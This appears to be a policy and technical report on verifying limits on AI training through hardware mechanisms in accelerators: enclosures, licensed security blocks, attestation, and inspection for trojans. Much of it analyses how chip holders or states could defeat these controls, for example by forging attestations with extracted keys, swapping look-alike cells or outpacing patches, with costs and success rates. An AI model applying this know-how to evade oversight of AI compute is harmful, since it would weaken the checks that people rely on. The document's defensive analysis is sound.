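An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the rest of the server. All data that crosses the wall of the enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for the links between accelerators. This is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure, even though it makes the enclosure larger.

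Commercial hardware is starting to encrypt the connections between accelerators. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, encrypts every connection between its processors. But in a guaranteeable chip, the guarantee processor would also have to control the keys. Encryption also can't replace the enclosure. Researchers at KU Leuven (2025) used access to the motherboard to defeat confidential computing on unenclosed servers without leaving a trace.

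Repairs are a bigger problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. That is at most about 360 faults, or 15 a year for every 100 accelerators. Many may have needed only a restart or a new cable, so suppose that 5% of accelerators need replacing each year (an invented figure). An enclosure with one accelerator then has an 86% chance of lasting three years without a replacement. With eight accelerators the chance is 29%, and with 72 it is practically zero.

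A rack-sized enclosure that stays shut would therefore need spares. At the same failure rate, about ten of the 72 accelerators would fail in three years, so the owner would have to buy around 17% more accelerators than the work requires. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would normally tolerate extra costs of 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it, and 20% only with strong political support. They add that spares work better in a rack like Nvidia's, where all accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own chips, where a failed device disrupts the traffic of neighbouring devices.

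Small enclosures avoid this, because a technician can swap the whole unit. They also make an attack more expensive per chip. If opening an enclosure costs an attacker $400,000, that is the cost per chip when it holds one accelerator, compared with about $5,600 when it holds 72. Large enclosures are easier to design and quicker to deploy, since they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. With a radio system, technicians could open and reseal large enclosures, but someone the verifier trusts would have to watch every repair.

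*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, places the security boundary around a whole cluster. It leaves the accelerators as they are and guards the links in and out with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. The parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, though that estimate comes from three weeks of research. The scheme assumes a guarded building that inspectors can enter, and it accepts that a few kilobits per second might leak out.

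False alarms limit how sensitive any of these systems can be. A lower threshold catches thinner needles but also reacts to more harmless changes, such as an ageing fan. If each of 16,000 enclosures raised a false alarm once in 100 years, and every alarm destroyed one $30,000 accelerator, the owner would lose 160 accelerators a year, worth $4.8 million. That is about 1% of what all the accelerators cost, which might be tolerable, but a false-alarm rate ten times higher would not be. The ten-day radio test is far too short to show which rate is realistic.

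A designer could reduce the losses by erasing only the keys after a weak signal and destroying the chip after a strong one. A verifier could then inspect an erased accelerator and return it to service. But a careful attacker would try to stay below the threshold for destruction, and would then have an accelerator that still works.

### Thousands of switches inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes protecting the accelerator by spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the die. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, only if it had a recent licence.

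To get a licence, a block generates a random number, which the chip holder passes on to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and sends the signature back. The block checks the signature using a public key built into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit. The block stops working when the allowance reaches zero, and switching the chip off also resets the allowance to zero. A chip holder can't reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new random number for each one.

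Each block would need roughly 40,000 transistors, assuming about 9,000 logic gates for the circuit that checks signatures and four transistors per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

The design has two advantages over an enclosure. Each block holds only a public key, so an attacker who reads out everything on the chip learns nothing useful. An attacker may also be able to defeat an enclosure by breaching it in one place, but with this design they have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie would place the security transistors beside the working ones, so that any slip ruins the chip. He also notes that the smallest features on modern accelerators are too fine for most ion beam tools to resolve.

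How reliably an attacker can alter each block matters more than the number of blocks. Suppose the attacker has to make 10,000 changes, and a single mistake ruins the chip. If 99.9% of the changes succeed, only one chip in 22,000 survives. At 99.99%, 37% of chips survive, and at 99.999%, 90% do. If a machine can do the work at one minute per change and $100 an hour, 10,000 changes would cost about $16,700 per chip, which is less than the $30,000 that an unlocked chip was worth in the earlier example. The protection therefore depends on the changes being too fine for an automated tool to make almost perfectly, which may be true today but may not remain true as tools improve.

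The blocks are most vulnerable through what they share, such as a key or a design. Whoever steals the authoriser's private key can license every chip that accepts it, without touching the hardware. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. A design error would be present in all 10,000 copies of a block, so he also suggests mixing several types. One type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must supply 50 of them. He estimates that even after five years of monthly licences, forging one would take about a year of guessing.

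Other weaknesses are harder to fix by adding more blocks. A programmer might find a way to compute using only circuits that no block controls. Someone in the supply chain could alter the design before manufacture. If the authoriser lost the private key and all its backups, every chip would permanently stop working. The licence requests could also worry the operators of a data centre that is cut off from the internet for secrecy, since stolen data is easy to hide in random numbers. Petrie puts the requests at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits each come to 160 kilobytes.

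The blocks also do much less than a guarantee processor. They can cap how many operations a chip performs before it needs another licence, but they can't detect whether those operations belong to a forbidden training run. They don't stop a thief from reading a model out of the chip's memory either. Petrie mentions licences for specific workloads as future work. For now, the blocks would be most useful as a second line of defence inside an enclosure, especially because they could keep an accelerator from working after an attacker cuts out the guarantee processor.

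### Time and cost of building it

Security blocks and antifuses have to be built into the accelerator's design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if Nvidia had started when this estimate was published in April 2025, the process would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which only a retrofit could achieve.

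Retrofitted parts are easier to separate from the accelerator, and a smuggler could divert chips before anyone had fitted the parts. Petrie and Aarne still recommend starting with retrofits. They prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can be replaced by third parties. They estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing data centres easily, deployment could take two to four years.

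Petrie and Aarne expect the enclosure to take 2 to 10 person-years of work, compared with 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor and about 24 for software that records what the accelerators compute. The figure is low because it covers only a tamper-evident enclosure made from existing seals, locks and cameras. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they think companies will probably develop it anyway to protect their models. They would make an enclosure that withstands an openly hostile state a separate project, so the $10–100 million would not pay for one, although the most demanding uses require it. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is possible.

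There are some signs of progress on enclosures for accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites work by Happel from the same year on tamper-proof enclosures. An earlier flexHEG prototype monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail, but it tests only the monitoring and not physical protection.

### Whether a state could get in

The central unknown is whether a state can defeat the best enclosures, and how much it would cost per chip. There is a reasonable case for confidence in the protection, because the best enclosures have no public record of a physical break. An accelerator could also have several layers of protection, so an attacker who got through the enclosure would still have to defeat the security blocks. The attacker would have to succeed thousands of times, on chips that lose much of their value within a few years.

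But the lack of public breaks is weak evidence that states cannot break these designs, since a state would have good reason to keep a successful method secret. Academic researchers have far less money and fewer people than states, and because the designs are secret, outsiders have had little chance to find their flaws. Petrie and Aarne think hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and that a state openly breaking a treaty might put thousands of experts to work on an attack. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, which addressed flexHEG, argued that an adversary with unlimited time to study a chip may eventually copy its design or extract its secrets.

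Doubts about protecting a chip from its owner are more convincing for the first chip, because a state that owns the hardware can practise on as many samples as it can afford and needs only one success to show that its method works. The case for confidence is stronger for the ten-thousandth chip, since some methods may never become fast or reliable enough to use at that scale. The public record of certified devices doesn't settle whether attacks can scale this way, because testers were trying to break into one device at a time.

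Money alone is unlikely to stop a state. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Even that project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, so it could afford to lose every second $30,000 chip to a destructive enclosure. Time is a more serious constraint, because a state would have to unlock about 14 chips a day to reach 10,000 in two years.

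## Failures that spread from one chip to every chip

An attacker who opens enclosures has to repeat the work on every chip. A firmware flaw may let one attack work on every chip that runs the same code. An attacker who steals the key that signs firmware updates doesn't need a flaw, because the chips will accept any update signed with it.

Forging attestations with one compromised chip can do as much damage as unlocking the 10,000 chips that might be needed to escape an enforced cap. A chip holder who extracts one guarantee processor's private key can falsely certify that a model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, whatever hardware they trained it on.

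### From the fused key to the signed report

Nvidia's H100 shows how the chain of trust works in a real accelerator. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. Only one small security processor on the chip can read that key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that when the chip starts, its root of trust checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware. The chip then opens an encrypted session with the host (the server's main processor) and issues a signed report of measurements (fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded). The key that signs the report derives from the identity in the fuses, and certificates link that identity to Nvidia.

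An H100 can't provide confidential computing alone. It needs a host processor from a company such as Intel or AMD, with its own fused secret, firmware and signed report. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the verifier also checks reports from both the host and the accelerator, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

What the verifier loses depends on which link fails:

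| Link that fails | What the attacker can do | Chips affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's secret key | Sign false statements in that chip's name | One | Stop trusting the key |
| Manufacturer's key for certifying chips | Invent chips that don't exist | All that rely on the key | New certificates for every genuine chip |
| Key for signing firmware | Load firmware without the rules | All that accept the key | Replace the key, if the chips allow it |
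| First code, fixed in the silicon | Take control before later checks run | All of that design | Often only new chips |
| Updatable firmware | Evade the rules or misuse the signing key | All on that version | Update |
| Host's report | Pair a genuine accelerator report with a false account of the machine | All whose verifier relies on that kind of host | Depends on the host's flaw |

The verifier also has to trust that nobody kept a copy of the fused secret. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this as one of six assumptions behind current products. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at a blockchain company, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep such secrets and that a government could order them to hand them over. The author admits that this is speculative, but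 the possibility alone might lead a rival state to refuse to rely on the chips. Bellemare would put a physically unclonable function in each chip, so that even the manufacturer could not predict the key. The manufacturer would still have to certify the chip, so its certification key would remain a target.

### Three cheap attacks in 2025

Confidential computing is the deployed technology most similar to a guaranteeable chip, and some proposals would build directly on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some controls on AI chips might need only software updates that use existing features such as secure boot. The record of those features therefore matters. Intel sells two versions of confidential computing. SGX isolates a program, and TDX isolates a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a cloud customer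 rents), as does AMD's current version, SEV-SNP.

Researchers published three physical attacks on these products in 2025 and a software attack on AMD's in 2026:

| Attack | What failed | Equipment | Access needed | Nvidia's attestation | In scope for the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of SGX attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Server's memory slots | No effect reported | No |
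| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy and integrity of memory under SGX and SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Server's memory slots | No effect reported | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of SGX and TDX attestation keys, and of data under SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Memory slots and control of the operating system | Bypassed | No |
| BadFuse (2026) | Secrecy of the root secret in AMD's first SEV-SNP processors | Nothing special | Control of the server's software and firmware | No effect reported | Yes, as an attack by the host's software |

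The low cost surprised even people who knew such attacks were possible. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and considered it within reach of hobbyists. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes. Either would be a trivial amount of time per machine for a chip holder with thousands of servers.

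Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign reports for machines that had no protection. A verifier who checked the signature and the security status would have found nothing wrong.

The attackers got past Nvidia's attestation without taking a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection. This worked because they had forged the host's report, which should have shown which machine the verifier was dealing with. A guarantee processor that shares an enclosure with its accelerator would avoid this weakness, as long as its reports don't depend on information from the host.

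TEE.fail and Battering RAM have a common cause, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). The processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which reveals information to anyone who can observe it. Intel's earlier consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to the weaker method to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, so those processors will always have the weakness.

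The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, although it noted that an integrity feature on newer processors gives some extra protection against Battering RAM. AMD gave much the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also rules out a fix for the type of attack that includes Battering RAM.

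The vendors do cover some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that memory encryption is meant to stop someone from reading memory chips after the power goes off, but Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use devices inserted into a running machine. Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes tampering with the link between host and accelerator but excludes opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. AMD has also repaired a flaw it considered out of scope. In December 2025 it released firmware against a physical attack on its security processor, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that firmware as an additional layer of defence.

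### A software attack on the root secret

The 2026 attack is more worrying for chips with built-in guarantees because it defeated a mechanism that AMD had designed to contain firmware flaws. Before SEV-SNP, each AMD processor signed its reports with one permanent key. Anyone who broke an old version of the firmware could take that key and claim to be running the newest version, so updates could not restore trust.

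AMD solved this by making the signing key depend on the firmware version. The processor starts with a root secret and repeatedly applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In a simplified example with version numbers from 0 to 255, version 11 receives the result of 244 hashes and version 10 the result of 245. Version 11 can compute version 10's value with one more hash, but version 10 cannot work backwards to version 11's. If someone breaks version 10, AMD can release version 11, and verifiers can require a signature that version 10 cannot produce.

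The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the root secret, because every version's key is derived from it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it using software alone on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They started from a flaw in old firmware loading that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. A second flaw, in the protection of the fuses, then exposed the secret. With it they could forge a report for any firmware version, presumably including future ones.

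AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the flaw disclosed in 2021. That answer is weak, because versioned keys are meant to keep a break of old firmware from endangering newer versions, and Shen and Qin showed that they fail to do so on Milan. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and each processor has its own root secret, so an attacker has to repeat the procedure on every machine. But the procedure doesn't require a laboratory, and they published the code.

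In early 2025, Google found that AMD processors used a weak hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. According to Unmitigated Risk, this allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. The attacker did not need to steal AMD's signing key, because the check itself was faulty. *Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack that breaks SEV-SNP through the processor's internal connections. The motherboard vendor's firmware helps configure these connections, even though the threat model treats that vendor as untrusted.

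### Limiting the damage

If each chip has its own key, stealing one key doesn't compromise the others. Secret, a blockchain network that relied on SGX, gave all its validating machines the same master key, so when Chuang and colleagues broke into one node, they obtained the key to the whole network. Separate keys also let a verifier notice when the same chip seems to be in two places at once. But a cheat hiding a training run will underreport activity, which looks just like an idle chip. Separate keys don't help much either when the extraction method is cheap and works on every chip, as with TEE.fail and BadFuse.

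The verifier can revoke a stolen key by no longer accepting signatures made with it. But someone first has to discover the theft, and a forged signature passes the same mathematical check as a genuine one. If all chips of one design are vulnerable, revoking individual keys isn't enough, and the verifier has to distrust the whole design. For 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, that would mean giving up guarantees on hardware worth $3 billion. The owners would press for an exception, and a government that depended on the same chips might well agree. Revocation also can't restrain a chip whose holder has removed its rules and no longer needs anyone to trust it.

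Forced updates repair flaws in firmware without replacing the chips. A verifier can refuse reports from old versions, and AMD (2026) publishes minimum version values for this purpose alongside its security fixes. The expiring licence proposed for flexHEG would go further by pressuring the chip holder to update, but an attacker who already controls the firmware that enforces the licence can ignore it. No update can rewrite code fixed in the silicon or replace an encryption engine. Updates also take time. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May.

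Attackers can also target the update system. Requiring several parties to sign each update protects it only if they keep their keys in separate places and each examine the update themselves. If five governments approve a file that only one contractor has reviewed, they provide little more protection than one government would.

Since TEE.fail, some users of confidential computing have started checking where the machine is as a defence. Intel has published a scheme that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers this the most important near-term development. It makes sense for a customer who trusts the physical security at Google's data centres but not at an unknown operator's site. It doesn't help against a chip holder who runs the data centre, because the suspected party would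 be the one vouching for the machine. An inspector could vouch for it instead, but then the guarantee would depend on inspections again.

### Simpler designs and formal proof

A small guarantee processor with a short list of functions would have far less code to attack than Nvidia's current system, which is closed and very complex. Gu and colleagues could not determine from public documents which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because a talk by the company conflicts with its patents. They also found that, to stay compatible with existing software, the system moves data between host and accelerator by many paths, each with its own protection.

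Publishing the design lets outsiders look for errors. Shen and Qin recount that after AMD released part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several flaws, including typing errors and insufficient input checks. Petrie and colleagues recommended open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) agrees that a separate processor is easier to harden physically but warns that it becomes a single point of failure.

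When many manufacturers copy open code, they also copy its mistakes. An industry group publishes reference code for the trusted platform module, a component that stores keys in ordinary computers. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reports a 2026 flaw in that code that could let an attacker obtain a certificate for a false attestation key. AMD believes that its products are affected. If rival states all adopted one open guarantee processor, they would share its flaws too. Two independent designs would reduce that risk but would require twice as much review.

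Formal verification can rule out whole classes of error, but only for properties that someone has written down. A proof that the start-up code checks signatures correctly doesn't establish whether an attacker can alter the fuses, unless the mathematical model includes them. On Milan, AMD had protected the critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing, a gap that is easy to overlook in a specification as well as in a design. Nertney calls immutability and formal verification the foundation of a root of trust. The two belong together because flaws in unchangeable code last as long as the chip. A proof is also far more practical for a small processor than for a whole accelerator, which is a good reason to keep the rules simple.

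### Whether the products were a fair test

Intel and AMD have worked on confidential computing for years, with large budgets and paying customers, and researchers still broke it with equipment that costs less than a laptop. This record may not mean that guaranteeable chips are out of reach, because the vendors never designed these products to resist their owners. They left physical attacks out of scope, expected data centres to keep intruders away from the machines, and chose a weaker form of encryption to support more memory.

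The reply is convincing for WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three need access to memory outside the processor, and a guaranteeable chip would keep its memory inside the enclosure. An H100's main memory is already in the same package as the processor, where Gu and colleagues expect probing to be difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The three attacks rule out using today's hosts to verify a hostile chip holder's claims, but they provide little evidence about how secure a well-made enclosure would be.

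It is much less convincing for BadFuse and *Fabricked*. AMD had promised protection against a host whose owner controls all its software, and that protection failed in both cases. An enclosure would not have stopped either attack, because the chip has to accept firmware and commands from outside. Designing a chip to resist physical attacks also doesn't guarantee that it will. Bellemare points out that the secure processors in some smartphones are meant to resist such attacks, and that researchers have attacked them anyway.

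The software failures therefore count against any plan that needs the first version to be flawless. They are weaker evidence against a small processor that does less, has had a public review and can recover after being compromised. No such processor has faced determined attackers while guarding thousands of valuable accelerators, so we can still only guess whether one would hold up.

### What AI changes in the search for flaws

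Much of the cost of a firmware attack is skilled labour. AMD's 2021 bulletin gave no usable details, so Shen and Qin had to reconstruct how the firmware worked before they could tell whether the flaw mattered. AI systems that can analyse code and test possible attacks would reduce this labour cost, which is part of the fixed cost in the break-even calculation. Chip holders with too few chips to justify a team of specialists could then afford to look for a flaw.

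A chip holder can also run the search in private. Success on ordinary software only roughly indicates how well this would work, because closed firmware's source code is not available to read and the firmware may not run outside the chip. Publishing the design would remove that obstacle for both attackers and defenders.

AI-assisted review helps defenders most before manufacture, when they can still correct everything. As an invented example, suppose a design contains ten serious flaws and a review has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is only 35%. With two flaws, the chance rises to 81%, or to 98% if the review also improves to 99% per flaw. Better tools and simpler designs therefore work best together. If a tool appears after the chips have shipped and the flaw is in permanent code, the tool helps attackers more, because defenders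 can find the flaw but not fix it.

When a flaw is in code that can be updated, the outcome depends on whether the fix is installed before someone exploits the flaw. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the code. If AI cuts the time from update to working attack to a few days, a chip holder with a three-month licence could refuse the update and exploit the flaw for most of the licence period. Weekly licences would leave less time for this, but thousands of accelerators would then depend on the signers being available every week.

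## Whether a distrustful party can check the chip and its claims

Security and verifiability are separate properties, and a chip can have either one without the other. Suppose a manufacturer builds a chip whose enclosure defeats every attack, whose firmware has no flaws and whose keys never leak, but hides in it a circuit that switches the rules off when it receives a secret message. The chip is secure against everyone except its maker, but it is not verifiable, because a buyer has no way of knowing about the circuit. Now suppose that several universities publish every detail of a simple guarantee processor, and rival states agree that the design is sound. This processor is verifiable, but if it sits on an open circuit board it is not secure, because the chip holder can wire around it in an afternoon.

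Making a chip more secure can make it harder to verify. Makers of tamper-resistant devices keep their designs secret as part of the protection, which leaves outsiders little to check. Petrie and Aarne note that a guarantee processor built deep into the accelerator would be harder to disable but also harder to audit. A tamper-responsive enclosure may destroy the chip when an inspector opens it, so inspectors have to examine the parts before the enclosure is closed and make sure nobody swaps them in the meantime.

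### Circuits that should not be there

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip, made during its design or manufacture. According to Bellemare, the designer of a component may add a secret function that isn't in its specification, or the manufacturer may alter a correct design. One malicious employee may be enough to do either.

Publishing the design mainly helps against a dishonest designer. Outsiders can read the published files, but the manufactured chip may differ from them. Most design companies send a layout, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to another company's factory. Someone with access to the layout in transit or at the factory can change it. Bellemare calls the missing step "proof of fabrication", a way to verify that the physical chip matches its open design.

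Ordinary testing can't provide this proof. Testers feed in data and compare the results with what the design should produce, but a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that nobody will hit by chance. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) concludes that comprehensive screening is infeasible. Quick tests offer little protection against changes that don't affect normal behaviour. Conclusive tests need special laboratories and a lot of time per chip, and some destroy the chip. Finding a trojan late is also expensive, because the remedy might be to replace millions of chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

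A designer might try to pack the layout so tightly that a trojan won't fit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest that tested this defence on 7-nanometre chip layouts. Four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, hardened a set of layouts, and three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest showed that trojans would fit, but it used only design files, so it didn't test whether an inspector would find them in a finished chip.

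### Photographing a chip and comparing it with the design

The most direct check is to take a finished chip apart. Technicians remove material from its back until the transistors are exposed, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the verifier can check only a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors evaluate the design and then check a few randomly selected chips against it.

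Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works in 2023, using chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (the newest). A red team altered the layouts so that they no longer matched the real chips, and a blue team had to find the differences. The alterations to each layout included six swapped cells. A cell is a standard building block that performs one small logical function, and a factory offers designers a library of several hundred types.

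*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same pictures with a new method based on vias, tiny vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. The method learns the typical dot pattern of each type of cell from up to 50 examples, then flags any cell on the chip that fits another type better than the one in the layout.

| Generation | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
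|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 swapped cells and missed half of those on the newest chip. The new method found all 24. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduces false alarms for three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction for only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, the new method misclassified bright specks in the pictures as vias thousands of times.

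Six cells per chip is also a very small test. A method that finds only 61% of swapped cells would find all six about one time in twenty. Dorschel and colleagues also had an easier task than the blue team, because the 2023 results were already public when they developed the new method.

### Cells that look the same

A more serious weakness of the 2023 test is that the red team chose its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that match, so a score of 1 means identical via patterns.

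The 28-nanometre library contains five pairs with a score of 1, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries contain one each. The closest pair in the 65-nanometre library scores 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter flips it. Some buffers and inverters in the 28-nanometre library have the same pattern of vias, as do two cells that compare a pair of signals and give opposite answers. The 28-nanometre chip contains 5,379 copies of one of these comparison cells, and an attacker could have swapped any of them for its opposite without changing the picture.

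Dorschel and colleagues tested what such a swap could do to the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. They targeted the circuit that decides whether a program may use protected functions. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the circuit grant every request. On a guarantee processor, a change like this could let the chip holder's software read the signing key or bypass the rules. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered chips. This trojan would be easy to notice in use, because every forbidden request would succeed. A version activated only by a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

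The remedy adds little area or power if designers apply it before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues had their design software avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The 28-nanometre processor grew by 0.013% and its power use rose by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the layout.

All these results assume an attacker who only swaps cells from the factory's own library. Dorschel and colleagues exclude changes to the manufacturing process, such as altering the chemical doping that makes a transistor conduct, which may not show up in an ordinary picture. They say no practical defence is feasible against an attacker without such limits. The restriction is reasonable if the worry is one corrupt employee, but much less so if a state has to rely on chips from a rival's factory, where the whole plant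 might cooperate in the attack. More advanced microscopy can reveal some doping changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

### The problem with advanced chips

The 28-nanometre generation is much older than the ones manufacturers use for AI accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common as features shrink, but their evidence is weak because they had only one library per generation, and the 40-nanometre library has fewer look-alikes than the older 65-nanometre one.

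Time is a more certain obstacle. If each pixel covers one square nanometre and the microscope spends two microseconds on it, photographing one square millimetre takes 23 days. One layer of an 820-square-millimetre accelerator would take a single microscope 52 years, and one layer of a 4-square-millimetre guarantee processor would take about three months. Pixels ten nanometres wide, which might be enough for a much older generation of chip, would cut those three months to less than a day. The bottleneck is the photography rather than the software, since Dorschel and colleagues needed little more than a day on a laptop to analyse the 28-nanometre chip, including a few hours of manual review.

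X-rays can show much finer structures in three dimensions. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas and colleagues (2024) imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Their technique combines overlapping X-ray patterns into one picture and was 170 times faster than earlier versions. The method is non-destructive in principle, but eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record* reports that the sample was less than 5 micrometres across and had been cut out of an AMD processor. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which better X-ray sources could in theory reduce to one. A square millimetre contains about 50,000 areas the size of the sample, so imaging it would take nearly six years even at an hour per area. X-rays could therefore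 check a few critical circuits, such as the one that compares signatures, but not a whole accelerator.

This is a strong argument for making the guarantee processor a separate chip, using an old manufacturing process so that inspectors can photograph it quickly. But a chip made this way may be too slow to double-check even one of a Blackwell chip's 192 blocks. The chip holder can also bypass a separate chip more easily than a processor inside the accelerator, so the enclosure has to be better.

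### How many chips to inspect

Let *f* be the fraction of chips that someone has altered, *d* the chance that an inspection detects an altered chip, and *n* the number of chips inspected. A single inspection finds an altered chip with probability *fd*. The chance that at least one of *n* inspections does so is

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

| Altered fraction (*f*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Chips inspected (*n*) | Chance of finding at least one |
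|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 | 95% |
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 300 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 6,000 | 95% |

Inspecting a sample of chips works well against large-scale cheating but hardly at all against an attacker who needs only one altered chip. In a delivery of 100,000 chips, a state that needs 10,000 unrestricted ones has to alter 10% of them, and inspecting 29 chips will probably expose it. If the state needs only one altered chip to sign false certificates, the chance that a sample of 300 includes it is 0.3%.

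Inspecting 6,000 chips would cost $180 million in hardware alone if each inspection destroyed a $30,000 accelerator. If the guarantee processor were a separate $50 part (an invented price), the same sample would cost $300,000 in hardware, though laboratory time would cost far more than the parts.

A trojan in the factory's masks, the stencils that print the circuits, appears on every chip made with them, so *f* is 100%. For five inspections with a detection rate of 50%, the formula gives an overly optimistic 97% chance of finding the trojan, because it treats the inspections as independent. If a trojan consists of look-alike cells, a method that misses it on one chip will miss it on every chip. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can detect the trojan at all, their chance of finding it is at most 50%, however many chips they inspect. Adding a second method based on different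 signs would help more than inspecting more chips.

The formula also assumes a random sample, so the verifier has to choose the chips, and must do so after the supplier can no longer sort them. Destructive inspection leaves a further gap because the chips that go into service have not been examined. Bellemare wants each attestation to be tied to a verified physical implementation, but with destructive methods that tie can only be statistical.

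### Programmable logic and voting

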